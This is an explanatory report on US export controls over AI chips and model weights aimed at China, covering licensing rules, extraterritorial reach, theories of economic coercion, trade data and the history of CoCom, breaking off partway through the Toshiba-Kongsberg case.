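# Export controls on AI chips and model weights in a divided trading world

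## How export controls work and what they cover in AI

An export control requires a government licence to send an item to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Governments apply these controls mostly to weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the advanced computer chips that developers use to train and run AI models, with China as the main target. The two countries still trade in almost everything else. Whether such a narrow restriction can last amid so much other trade is disputed. The answer depends partly on what the rules cover, whom they bind, and how much discretion officials have to grant licences.

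The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules for dual-use goods, the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Act directs the agency to control items that could serve threatening military programmes, spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine US foreign policy, including on human rights. The agency argues that advanced chips meet all of those tests, because they speed up weapons design and mass surveillance as readily as they speed up commercial software. Criminal violations of the Act are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

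### Tariffs, sanctions, embargoes and investment rules

Export controls are often grouped with other kinds of economic pressure, such as tariffs, which work differently. A tariff is a tax on goods entering a country, so it raises the price but still lets the buyer decide whether to purchase. When an export requires a licence, an official decides whether the sale can go ahead.

In January 2026 the US government used export controls and a tariff on the same chips within two days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased the licensing of chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 for China, and President Trump then put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of advanced AI chips not meant for use in the United States (Mondaq, 2026). The licence rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, so a chip made in Asia has to enter the country on its way to China, and the tariff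 is due when it does. The government probably chose this route because the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) pointed out after the government arranged to take 15 per cent of the proceeds from certain licensed chip sales.

Sanctions target a person, company or government, and can block payments and property as well as goods. The Treasury administers most US sanctions. An embargo stops all or nearly all trade with a country, as the US embargo on Cuba does. China is under a US arms embargo, which covers weapons but not ordinary trade. Governments use investment screening to review foreign purchases of domestic companies. Since a 2023 executive order, the United States has also restricted American investment in advanced chips and some kinds of AI in China.

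### Why AI needs so many chips

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running data through the program, measuring the error in its predictions, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this across the whole dataset.

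Engineers estimate the arithmetic with a rule of thumb: six operations for every weight and every unit of training text, a unit being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion units of text therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in practice, would need about 475 years to perform 6 × 10^24 operations. Ten thousand of these chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need two and a half weeks. Developers therefore buy chips by the thousand, and the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip.

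Running the finished model takes far less arithmetic per answer than training it did, but it still takes a lot of hardware. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 200 gigabytes. That is more than the memory of a single H200, so each copy needs several chips, and a service with millions of users runs many copies.

Most users of AI chips don't own them but rent their computing power over a network from a cloud provider, which keeps the chips in its data centre. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the customer receives no chip, software or technology. This matters legally because export law developed around shipments. BIS is trying to fit rentals into that law with its November 2026 rule on remote access.

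### How a chip gets made

Production starts when engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD design the circuits with specialised software, known as electronic design automation. A fabrication plant, often a separate company called a foundry, then builds the circuits on silicon wafers by repeatedly printing patterns with light, depositing thin layers of material and etching parts of them away. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. Packaging companies join the processor and memory into one unit and test it. All of this depends on manufacturing machines, which the industry calls tools and only a few companies know how to build.

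US export controls now cover every stage of chip production. For a while they concentrated on processors and the tools for making them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to memory in December 2024. The following month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) put new checks on foundries and packagers, who must now presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is controlled unless they can show otherwise.

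Export controls tend not to work well when they cover one stage of chip production and leave the next one open. For example, the Congressional Research Service notes that advanced packaging may let a manufacturer combine several older-generation chips into a unit that competes with a newer one.

The controls have not ended the chip trade with China, even in chipmaking equipment. Direct US exports of this equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021 and were still $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the same agency. It also found that older-generation chip technology, materials and much joint research remained open to Chinese firms as of August 2025.

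### One server order, step by step

In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For example, a manufacturer in Texas might get an order from an online retailer in Shenzhen, China, for 100 servers, each with eight H200 chips. The retailer wants them for a customer-service chatbot.

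The manufacturer first classifies the server. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its measured performance. An office laptop would fall in a much less restricted class, and the manufacturer could usually ship it without a licence.

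The exporter next checks the destination. For most items, this means consulting a chart of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that an "X" in the box for that item and country signals a control. The chip rules instead name whole groups of countries. The most important is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also in the group. Macau isn't, so the rules mention it separately each time. The Texan manufacturer needs a licence because Shenzhen is in China.

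The manufacturer must then check who owns the retailer and whether the retailer, or anyone else in the transaction, is on a US list of restricted parties. Next, it must consider how the servers will be used. A chatbot for shoppers raises no obvious objection, but if the manufacturer learns that the servers will also process surveillance footage for the police, the license application will probably be denied.

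The application goes to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review it. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case can go through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries and then to the president.

The review policy for an item and destination determines where officials start when they consider a licence application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. BIS made clear in October 2023 that even a presumption of denial leaves room to consider and approve individual cases, according to the Congressional Research Service.

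H200-class chips for China moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, so the Shenzhen order has a chance. The conditions are heavy, though. As Mondaq lists them, the applicant must show among other things that

- an independent laboratory in the United States has confirmed the chips' performance;
- the computing power sold to China and Macau stays below half of what American customers have received for use at home;
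- the sale delays no American order and takes no factory capacity from one;
- the buyer has procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the servers remotely.

For a faster chip than the H200, the presumption of denial would still apply.

If the servers go instead to a Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of the Shenzhen retailer, the manufacturer still needs a licence, because the rules depend on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), this test was meant to stop companies from obtaining chips through foreign branches.

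Until November 2026, exporting chips to a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner did not require a licence on the basis of location alone. It now does, because BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to the roughly 40 already covered, judging that chips were at higher risk of diversion there. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files certain reports. In the same situation, a German bank in Frankfurt would not need a licence.

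### Reaching goods, people and companies outside the usual path

Instead of buying from Texas, the retailer might order from a server maker in Taiwan that uses chips from a Taiwanese plant. The shipment would never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule could still apply, because it covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out separate tests for the product and the destination. An AI chip passes the product test if it meets the performance parameters and is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or is made in a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. The destination must also qualify, so the rule would not cover the same chip on its way to a Japanese university. The supplier must have "knowledge"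 of the destination, a standard that limits a company's liability when buyers mislead it.

US export controls can apply to a foreign-made item with no American parts if the machine that made it was designed in the United States. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to some foreign chipmaking tools because they contain even a single American chip.

Companies objected early on that such rules would encourage foreign manufacturers to "design out" American components, causing lasting losses for American suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it had used a "scalpel approach" and would consider how easily a buyer could replace an item. The bureau thus accepted that the incentive exists. Its argument holds only while the controls stay narrow, and they have grown several times since.

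The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, often even with items that would not otherwise require one. The Chinese electronics company Huawei is the best-known entry. Because the restrictions apply to named entities, companies can reorganise to avoid them. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed business with American suppliers.

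BIS can also impose licence requirements privately, through an is-informed letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) traces this power to a provision of the 2018 Act on activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and notes that Commerce has used it fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS can send and withdraw these letters quickly. It sent them to makers of chip-design software in May 2025, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

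An export can also take place inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled manufacturing know-how to a Chinese engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The company needs a licence if sending the same material to China would require one. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications, about 4 per cent of all the applications it reviewed. About 44 per cent of the deemed-export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

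### The rules since October 2022

The main steps so far have gone in both directions.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools bound for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS catches chips that Nvidia had adjusted to fall just under the limits, and extends the controls to more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Congressional Research Service |
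| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools, and puts 140 names on the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, and new checks for foundries and packagers | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Just Security |
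| January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review | Mondaq |
| June 2026 | The government orders the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models | Just Security |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Legal 500 |

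The rescission also removed model weights from the control list. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the deleted entry as a control on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights", although the January 2025 rule was about artificial intelligence.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text, which for now defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. So "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) means AI chips and servers. Agencies need not rewrite older regulations,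 and some were still writing "AI" in early December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Researchers and AI companies typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

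## Selective control, economic warfare and the case that both trade and denial can last

A government may restrict trade with a rival to keep certain items away from the rival's armed forces, to weaken its whole economy, or to get something in return for lifting the restriction. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno separated these aims in *Economic Containment* (1992), a study of CoCom, the committee through which Western states and Japan controlled technology sales to communist countries from 1949 to 1994. The aim determines what it would mean for a control to last.

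Selective control, which Mastanduno calls a strategic embargo, denies a rival a short list of militarily important items while other trade continues. Economic warfare restricts trade broadly, on the theory that a poorer rival will be a weaker one. Scholars disagree about whether breadth or intention defines economic warfare, and some officials have reserved the term for very broad restrictions. In November 1950, with Chinese troops fighting in Korea, the State Department's Troy Perkins wrote that controls as strict as those on the Soviet Union, plus an oil embargo, still fell short of all-out economic warfare against China. All-out economic warfare would also have required a complete embargo on Chinese goods, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. The chip rules are far less restrictive than such a policy.

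A government that imposes an export control as a bargaining counter plans to lift it in exchange for something, so the control has failed if it lasts. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. By August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) treats the episode as evidence that bargaining undermines the military purpose of controls. If the H20 mattered to China's armed forces, the United States traded away a military advantage, and if it didn't, the security case for restricting it was weak. A defender of the deal could answer that the minerals mattered more.

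In practice, governments mix these aims. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, writes that in 2019 and 2020 the Commerce Department restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China while President Trump's trade representative urged Beijing to buy more of both.

### Buttons, grain, machine tools and chips

Selective control makes sense only for items that contribute to military strength and are hard for the rival to make or buy elsewhere. Soldiers need buttons on their uniforms, but an embargo on buttons would achieve nothing because any industrial country can make them.

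Grain is harder to classify. Imported grain doesn't improve any weapon, but a country that buys it cheaply can move workers and money from farming to other things, including arms factories. The same argument applies to nearly every import, since people generally buy abroad what would cost them more to produce at home, so accepting it as a reason for export controls means accepting economic warfare. Some American politicians do accept it. Lind and Mastanduno quote Congressman Blaine Luetkemeyer, who wanted to stop "everything going to China" because trade helps to pay for its military. President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980 to punish it for invading Afghanistan. President Reagan lifted the restriction the following year, with Soviet troops still there.

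Machine tools suit selective control much better, because precision often separates military uses from civilian ones. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which Lind and Mastanduno think probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally supplied milling equipment that made Soviet submarine propellers quieter. Bown cites an estimate that new ways of tracking the submarines would cost $8 billion. Sales near the CoCom limits were still open to argument, and France defended a similar sale on the grounds that its machines were only "slightly above" them.

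An AI chip's specifications don't show how it will be used. The same H200s that run a retailer's chatbot could simulate explosions without modification. Lind and Mastanduno describe how the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons, obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips despite being on a US blacklist. Versions of them were for sale on Taobao, one of China's largest shopping sites.

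A Cold War example helps to classify such chips. The CIA judged in 1982 that Soviet factories could make enough basic integrated circuits for the military, but not for the whole economy. Under selective control, the West could have sold the Soviet Union more of these circuits, because the military would have had enough anyway. It would still have withheld the manufacturing know-how, which could have led to better circuits. Under economic warfare, it would have withheld both.

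A Chinese weapons laboratory probably also gets the chips it needs before a retailer does. If so, a ban on AI chips mostly affects commercial users. The ban still counts as selective control if the large AI models that depend on them are themselves militarily important. Otherwise it is closer to economic warfare against one industry.

### What it means for a control to last

People who ask whether the controls can be sustained may have any of four conditions in mind:

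- the rule stays in force;
- it still denies the rival something that matters;
- its cost stays bearable for the countries that impose it;
- other trade goes on.

An export control can stay in force long after it has stopped keeping goods from its targets. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on keeping controls on personal computers that, as the Economist said at the time, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places". The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington research institute, makes a similar criticism of the sanctions on Russia after 2014, which continued while Moscow adapted to them. Similarly, the US still requires licences to export H200s to China, but this denies China little if officials approve most applications.

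*The End of Export Controls*, by James Lewis, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, focuses mainly on the cost of controls. After China learned from launching American satellites, the United States blocked exports of satellites and their components. European manufacturers responded by developing their own component suppliers, and American companies permanently lost market share. The United States also banned exports of strong encryption software until 1999, when it dropped the ban because foreign companies were displacing American ones.

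Controls can also work tolerably well when there is hardly any other trade. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom did reasonably well in the 1960s, when it concentrated on a narrow list. But the West and the Soviet bloc traded little at the time, so the restrictions cost little. Wilse-Samson adds in *Historical Cases and Contemporary Applications* that the low volume of trade also left the West with less leverage. CoCom is therefore weak evidence that denial can coexist with as much trade as China now has with the United States and its partners.

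### The case in seven premises

The case that the United States can withhold advanced AI technology from China for years, and go on trading with it in most other things, rests on these premises:

1. Officials can define the restricted items narrowly enough to leave other trade alone.
2. All the countries that could supply the items restrict them, and keep doing so.
3. Smugglers and front companies divert only a small share.
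4. The rules also cover people who rent computing power instead of buying chips.
5. Developers can keep model weights and other controlled software from being copied or published.
6. China cannot soon make adequate replacements.
7. Chinese retaliation does not force the United States or its partners to retreat.

Selective control needs a workable definition of the items that matter. Without one, officials either miss those items or keep adding ordinary goods to the list, as CoCom's members did. Political shocks make selective control harder. After trucks from a Soviet plant with Western equipment were used in the invasion of Afghanistan, American politicians attacked sales that officials had considered harmless.

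Controls also require agreement among suppliers, but only among those able to replace the lost sales. Bown points out that if Dutch and Japanese toolmakers took over the sales that American companies gave up, the controls would hurt the American companies without protecting anyone's security. Bown also doubts that Washington can rely for long on applying its own law to allied companies, because Dutch and Japanese leaders have to persuade their own voters that the restrictions are in their interest. If China can retaliate with more harm than Washington or its partners will accept, they will drop a control, however well it was working.

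Diversion, rental and replacement are matters of degree, and they add up. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would buy a million advanced chips a year. With controls, they smuggle in 100,000, rent the equivalent of 150,000 abroad and buy Chinese chips with the computing power of another 250,000. The controls then deny them

1,000,000 − (100,000 + 150,000 + 250,000) = 500,000 chips,

or half of what they wanted. These numbers are invented, but they show that several modest leaks can do as much damage as one large one. They also show why a total is not enough to judge by. Half a million chips could still supply one or two leading developers very well, if the government directed the chips to them.

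Keeping model weights secure is necessary for only some of the aims of export controls. If the United States wants to deny China a particular model, a single leaked copy of the weights defeats that aim. Controls on chips would still limit how many users the leaked model could serve.

Critics disagree about the premise on replacement. Lewis argues that bans on chips have only accelerated China's efforts to build its own industry, whereas joint controls on manufacturing equipment have set it back years. On this view, the best policy is to sell China chips but withhold the machines that make them. Lind and Mastanduno are more pessimistic, because they think China absorbs foreign technology far better than the Soviet Union did. Yet some of their evidence suggests partial success, including an estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of the weaker H800 chips to do the work of 1,000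 H100s. Controls with that effect have failed if the aim was to stop Chinese AI, but not if the aim was to slow its development and raise its cost.

### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the classic account of trade and power in 1945. Trade strengthens a country by supplying things it lacks. It also gives the seller influence, because the seller can threaten to stop, and this threat is more serious when the buyer has few alternatives. Hirschman therefore measured how concentrated a country's trade was. In the modern version of his index, economists square each partner's share of the trade and add the results. Ten equal suppliers give 0.10, while one supplier with 90 per cent and another with 10 give 0.82. Hirschman thought a textbook for a modern prince would need new chapters on quotas, exchange controls and similar weapons, as Mastanduno recalls in *Economics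 and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship*.

For AI chips, the two effects conflict. When Nvidia sells H200s to China, Chinese developers gain computing power but remain dependent on an American supplier. A ban takes away the computing power and, in time, the dependence. Much of the dispute between supporters of the controls and critics like Lewis is about whether the computing power or the dependence matters more.

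Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied similar reasoning to global networks. Payments, data and chip production all pass through a few central points, and a government with authority over one of them can use it to gather information or cut off an adversary. They call this weaponized interdependence. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the power exists but doubt that governments can use it with restraint for long. The dominant country is tempted to restrict more than the central point requires, its partners become reluctant to enforce the rules, and the target finds ways around them.

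Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model how overuse can erode this kind of power. A dominant country, the hegemon, sells an input that foreign firms can partly replace with a home-made alternative. Foreign governments move first, and may subsidise the alternative or discourage use of the import. The hegemon then demands payments or other concessions from each firm, and threatens to cut off those that refuse. A firm agrees only if

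V − T ≥ V₀,

where V is its profit with the input, T is the cost of meeting the demands and V₀ is its profit without the input. The hegemon raises T until the two sides are equal.

Suppose a firm would earn 100 with the input and 60 without it. The hegemon can take 40, which leaves the firm with the 60 it would have earned anyway. Its government then gains nothing from the imported input and has a strong reason to improve the alternative. In the simplest version of the model, all foreign governments shut the import out completely. The hegemon loses its power, and every country ends up worse off than if coercion had been impossible. But if the hegemon could credibly promise never to take more than 10, the firm would keep at least 90 and its government would have much less reason to shut the import out.

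Clayton and colleagues also find that power falls off quickly once alternatives appear. A hegemon that controls 95 per cent of an input is much stronger than one that controls 85 per cent, because the second leaves three times as much supply outside its control. With their type of production function and an illustrative elasticity of substitution of 3, losing the hegemon's share would multiply the effective cost of the input by about 4.5 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. China could therefore weaken American leverage considerably without matching Nvidia's whole output.

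The model fits export controls imperfectly because it is about threats, and a lasting ban is a threat already carried out. A Chinese company that already cannot buy a chip has nothing more to lose by defying Washington. The model applies better to buyers who still have access, such as Malaysian data centres or Chinese companies that use older American chips. Each time the controls expand, these buyers have more reason to find other suppliers. The economist Alasdair Smith similarly argued that firms in East-West trade adjust their investments in advance when they expect embargoes, and that the United States may have ended up with the worst combination, a reputation for imposing embargoes that don't work.

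### Trade between the blocs

During the Cold War, trade between the opposing blocs fell from about 10–15 per cent of world trade to less than 5 per cent, according to the IMF's *Cold War II* (2023). Afterwards, it grew to almost a quarter of world trade.

The recent decline is much smaller. Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Global Linkages*, used countries' votes at the United Nations to sort them into a US-leaning bloc, a China-leaning bloc and a nonaligned group. They compared trade between the two blocs with trade inside them, controlling for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance, and for changes in each country's overall trade. From Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to early 2024, trade between the blocs fell by about 11 per cent relative to trade within them. The same method gives a fall of 67 per cent for the Cold War. With a narrower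 definition of the blocs, the recent estimate is about the same size but not precise enough to rule out zero change.

An average over more than four decades makes the fall in trade during the Cold War look more abrupt than it was. Trade between the blocs took at least five years to fall significantly and more than a decade to reach its lowest point, so the first two years after 2022 don't look very different from the first years after 1947. But countries have much more to lose now, because global goods trade was about 44 per cent of world output in 2019–2023, compared with 12 per cent at the start of the Cold War.

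China's share of US goods imports fell from 22 per cent in 2017 to 14 per cent in 2023, but nonaligned countries such as Vietnam and Mexico sold more to the United States while buying more from China. Gopinath and colleagues found no sign of such "connector" countries in the Cold War. These countries help trade continue, but restricted chips can move along the same routes.

The gap between trade within blocs and trade between them widened again in 2025, when US imports from China fell by 29 per cent, according to a World Trade Organization (WTO) text carried by eTrade for all. *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom but cuts services outlook* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the WTO had concluded that the gap was no longer widening.

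Chinese customs data show a similar pattern. China's trade with the United States grew by 6.3 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 24.2 per cent for Southeast Asia and 20 per cent overall, according to Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace in first 10 months* (2026). The American share of China's trade therefore shrank by about a ninth. In October alone, China's exports to the United States were 32.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Milliyet's *Çin'in ihracatı ekimde arttı* (2026), but 2025 was a very weak year for those exports.

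The Business Times reported that goods used for AI accounted for 47 per cent of the increase in the value of world goods trade in the first half of 2026, and China's exports of integrated circuits roughly doubled in the first ten months. So far, the controls have coexisted with a boom in the industry they restrict. The US-Chinese trade truce is short-term, however. Beijing announced a two-month extension on 9 November 2026, a day before the truce was due to expire, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's trade surplus tops $1 trillion as exports surge* (2026).

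## CoCom, 1949 to 1994

CoCom is the longest test so far of whether governments can keep advanced technology from a rival while selling that rival other things. The United States and its allies created the committee in 1949, and from January 1950 their representatives met in Paris to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. By the end, its seventeen members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

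### An agreement without a treaty

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement whose members made political commitments but had no legal obligations to each other. They kept its work secret, partly to hide it from Soviet intelligence and partly to avoid opposition at home. In the 1980s, CoCom had a secretariat of only about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

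The members kept three lists, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods. A dual-use item could qualify if it was used mainly to make arms, if it contained unique know-how that would help to make them, or if it would fill a gap in arms production that the communist countries were unlikely to fill themselves.

CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so any one government could keep an item off the list. Once an item was listed, any one government could also block its sale. According to Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, the United States used this veto most often.

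A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, usually by arguing that the item had lost its military importance or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. The other members had 18 days to answer, and two more weeks if they couldn't decide. Governments could approve sales of items on the less sensitive half of the dual-use list themselves. In the 1970s, when East and West were trying to improve relations, exceptions numbered in the thousands each year.

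Each member country enforced the rules with its own customs officers, police and courts. Before a shipment left, the importer's government could certify that the goods were coming to its territory and would not leave without its permission. CoCom had no penalties for members that ignored the rules. The Soviet Union also routed restricted goods through neutral countries that did not belong to CoCom, such as Sweden, Austria and Switzerland.

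Cyril Bath, an American machine-tool company, discovered the weakness of this system after it applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused at first because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry. It changed its mind when it learned that the Soviet Union could get the same kind of machine from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that French companies had already exported such presses without asking CoCom, but France never admitted it. CoCom refused the exception, so the American company lost the sale even though the Soviet Union already had presses from France.

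### A harsher embargo on China

After China entered the Korean War, the United States led its allies in forming a second committee, ChinCom, with stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap between the two sets of rules the China differential. Galeev and Sastry argue in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom was for a long technological competition with another superpower, while ChinCom was a punishment for what American officials called Chinese aggression in Korea.

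The extra export controls that punished China became harder to justify after the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953. Britain abandoned this "China differential" in 1957, other allies followed, and CoCom took over ChinCom's work that year. The United States kept its own stricter rules until President Nixon began to improve relations with Beijing.

By the 1980s, the United States had looser export rules for China than for the Soviet Union. Marks describes a "two times" policy, under which China could buy technology at twice the level that the Soviet Union had been allowed before it invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 the Commerce Department moved China into the same country group as America's Western European allies, although the most sensitive items still needed individual approval. The United States loosened its rules because it wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, even though Chinese weapons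 were no less dangerous than before.

### Why the lists grew

CoCom's early lists were broad enough to include typewriters. In the later 1950s and the 1960s, the United States mostly accepted its allies' preference for shorter lists, but it repeatedly pressed for more controls when it felt threatened. During the Korean War, and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials wanted to weaken what they called the Soviet "war economy", which meant restricting goods far removed from military use.

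The lists also grew longer because the Pentagon changed how it thought about technology. In 1976 a Defense Department task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that the government should worry less about products and more about the know-how for designing and making them. A country that learns to make computers can build as many as it needs. The Bucy Report recommended concentrating on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, on "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing, and on products that came with sophisticated information about how to use them.

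According to *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), the task force wanted to preserve lead time, the number of years by which American military technology was ahead, and proposed a specific list of critical technologies for that purpose. It did not expect to stop Soviet progress. In principle, this approach could have freed many finished products from control if a buyer could learn little from them.

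In practice it added to the controls. The Defense Department drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List of about 800 pages, covering fifteen broad areas such as computer networking, sensors and advanced optics. Know-how is harder to confine to civilian uses than a product is, since an engineer who can make a better civilian chip can usually make a better military one. The task force even wanted to control widespread commercial use of computers because such use would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology, a rationale that could make almost any modern office machine strategic.

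It also recommended that neutral countries receive only technology that the United States would be willing to send directly to communist countries. As Levin and colleagues point out, this would have put every country outside CoCom under essentially the same controls as the Soviet Union.

Domestic politics also made American controls stricter. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, and officials learned to refuse licences when in doubt. The Export Administration Act of 1979 also let the president restrict exports for reasons of foreign policy. Presidents Carter and Reagan used such powers to respond to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the repression in Poland. George Shultz, a businessman who later became Reagan's secretary of state, called this use of controls "light switch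 diplomacy". Companies could not plan around restrictions that changed with political events.

The allies went along with only part of this. In the late 1980s the main American list had 214 numbered categories, of which 124 matched CoCom's. For the rest, American companies faced restrictions that their European and Japanese competitors did not. Bown writes that the allies increasingly suspected Washington of defining items to catch European and Japanese products and spare American ones.

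### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States could try to close this gap by applying its own law to foreign companies. It was the only CoCom member that claimed control over its goods and technology after export, and today's foreign direct product rule rests on the same claim. In 1982 the United States used this power against its closest allies.

Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration disliked the project, which would earn the Soviet Union foreign currency and make Europe more dependent on its gas. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from supplying the pipeline. The following June he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences.

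European governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, normally one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister accused the United States of economic warfare against its allies. European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted it in November 1982. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a judgement that the embargo had left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

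The United States was applying extraterritorial pressure over the pipeline in unusually bad conditions. The companies had already signed contracts, their governments wanted the gas, and the case against the pipeline was mostly about Soviet earnings and European dependence. Reagan had also weakened the American position by letting farmers resume grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when allies agree that an item is dangerous but differ over how strictly to control it. But it shows that American legal claims over foreign companies depend on foreign governments, which can order those companies to disobey.

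### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

Almost nobody in the alliance would have defended the sale of machines for making quieter submarines. Two allied companies sold them anyway.

An American naval spy ring led by John Walker had told Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. Blades make noise when they cause sudden pressure changes in the water, known as cavitation, and when they cut through the hull's wake. More accurately machined blades are quieter, and the Soviet Union began looking in the West for machine tools that could produce them.

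In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes Tekmashimport as linked to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine brought in its usual export broker, C. Itoh, to avoid raising suspicion. Kongsberg Trade, part of the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, agreed to supply the computers to control the machines.

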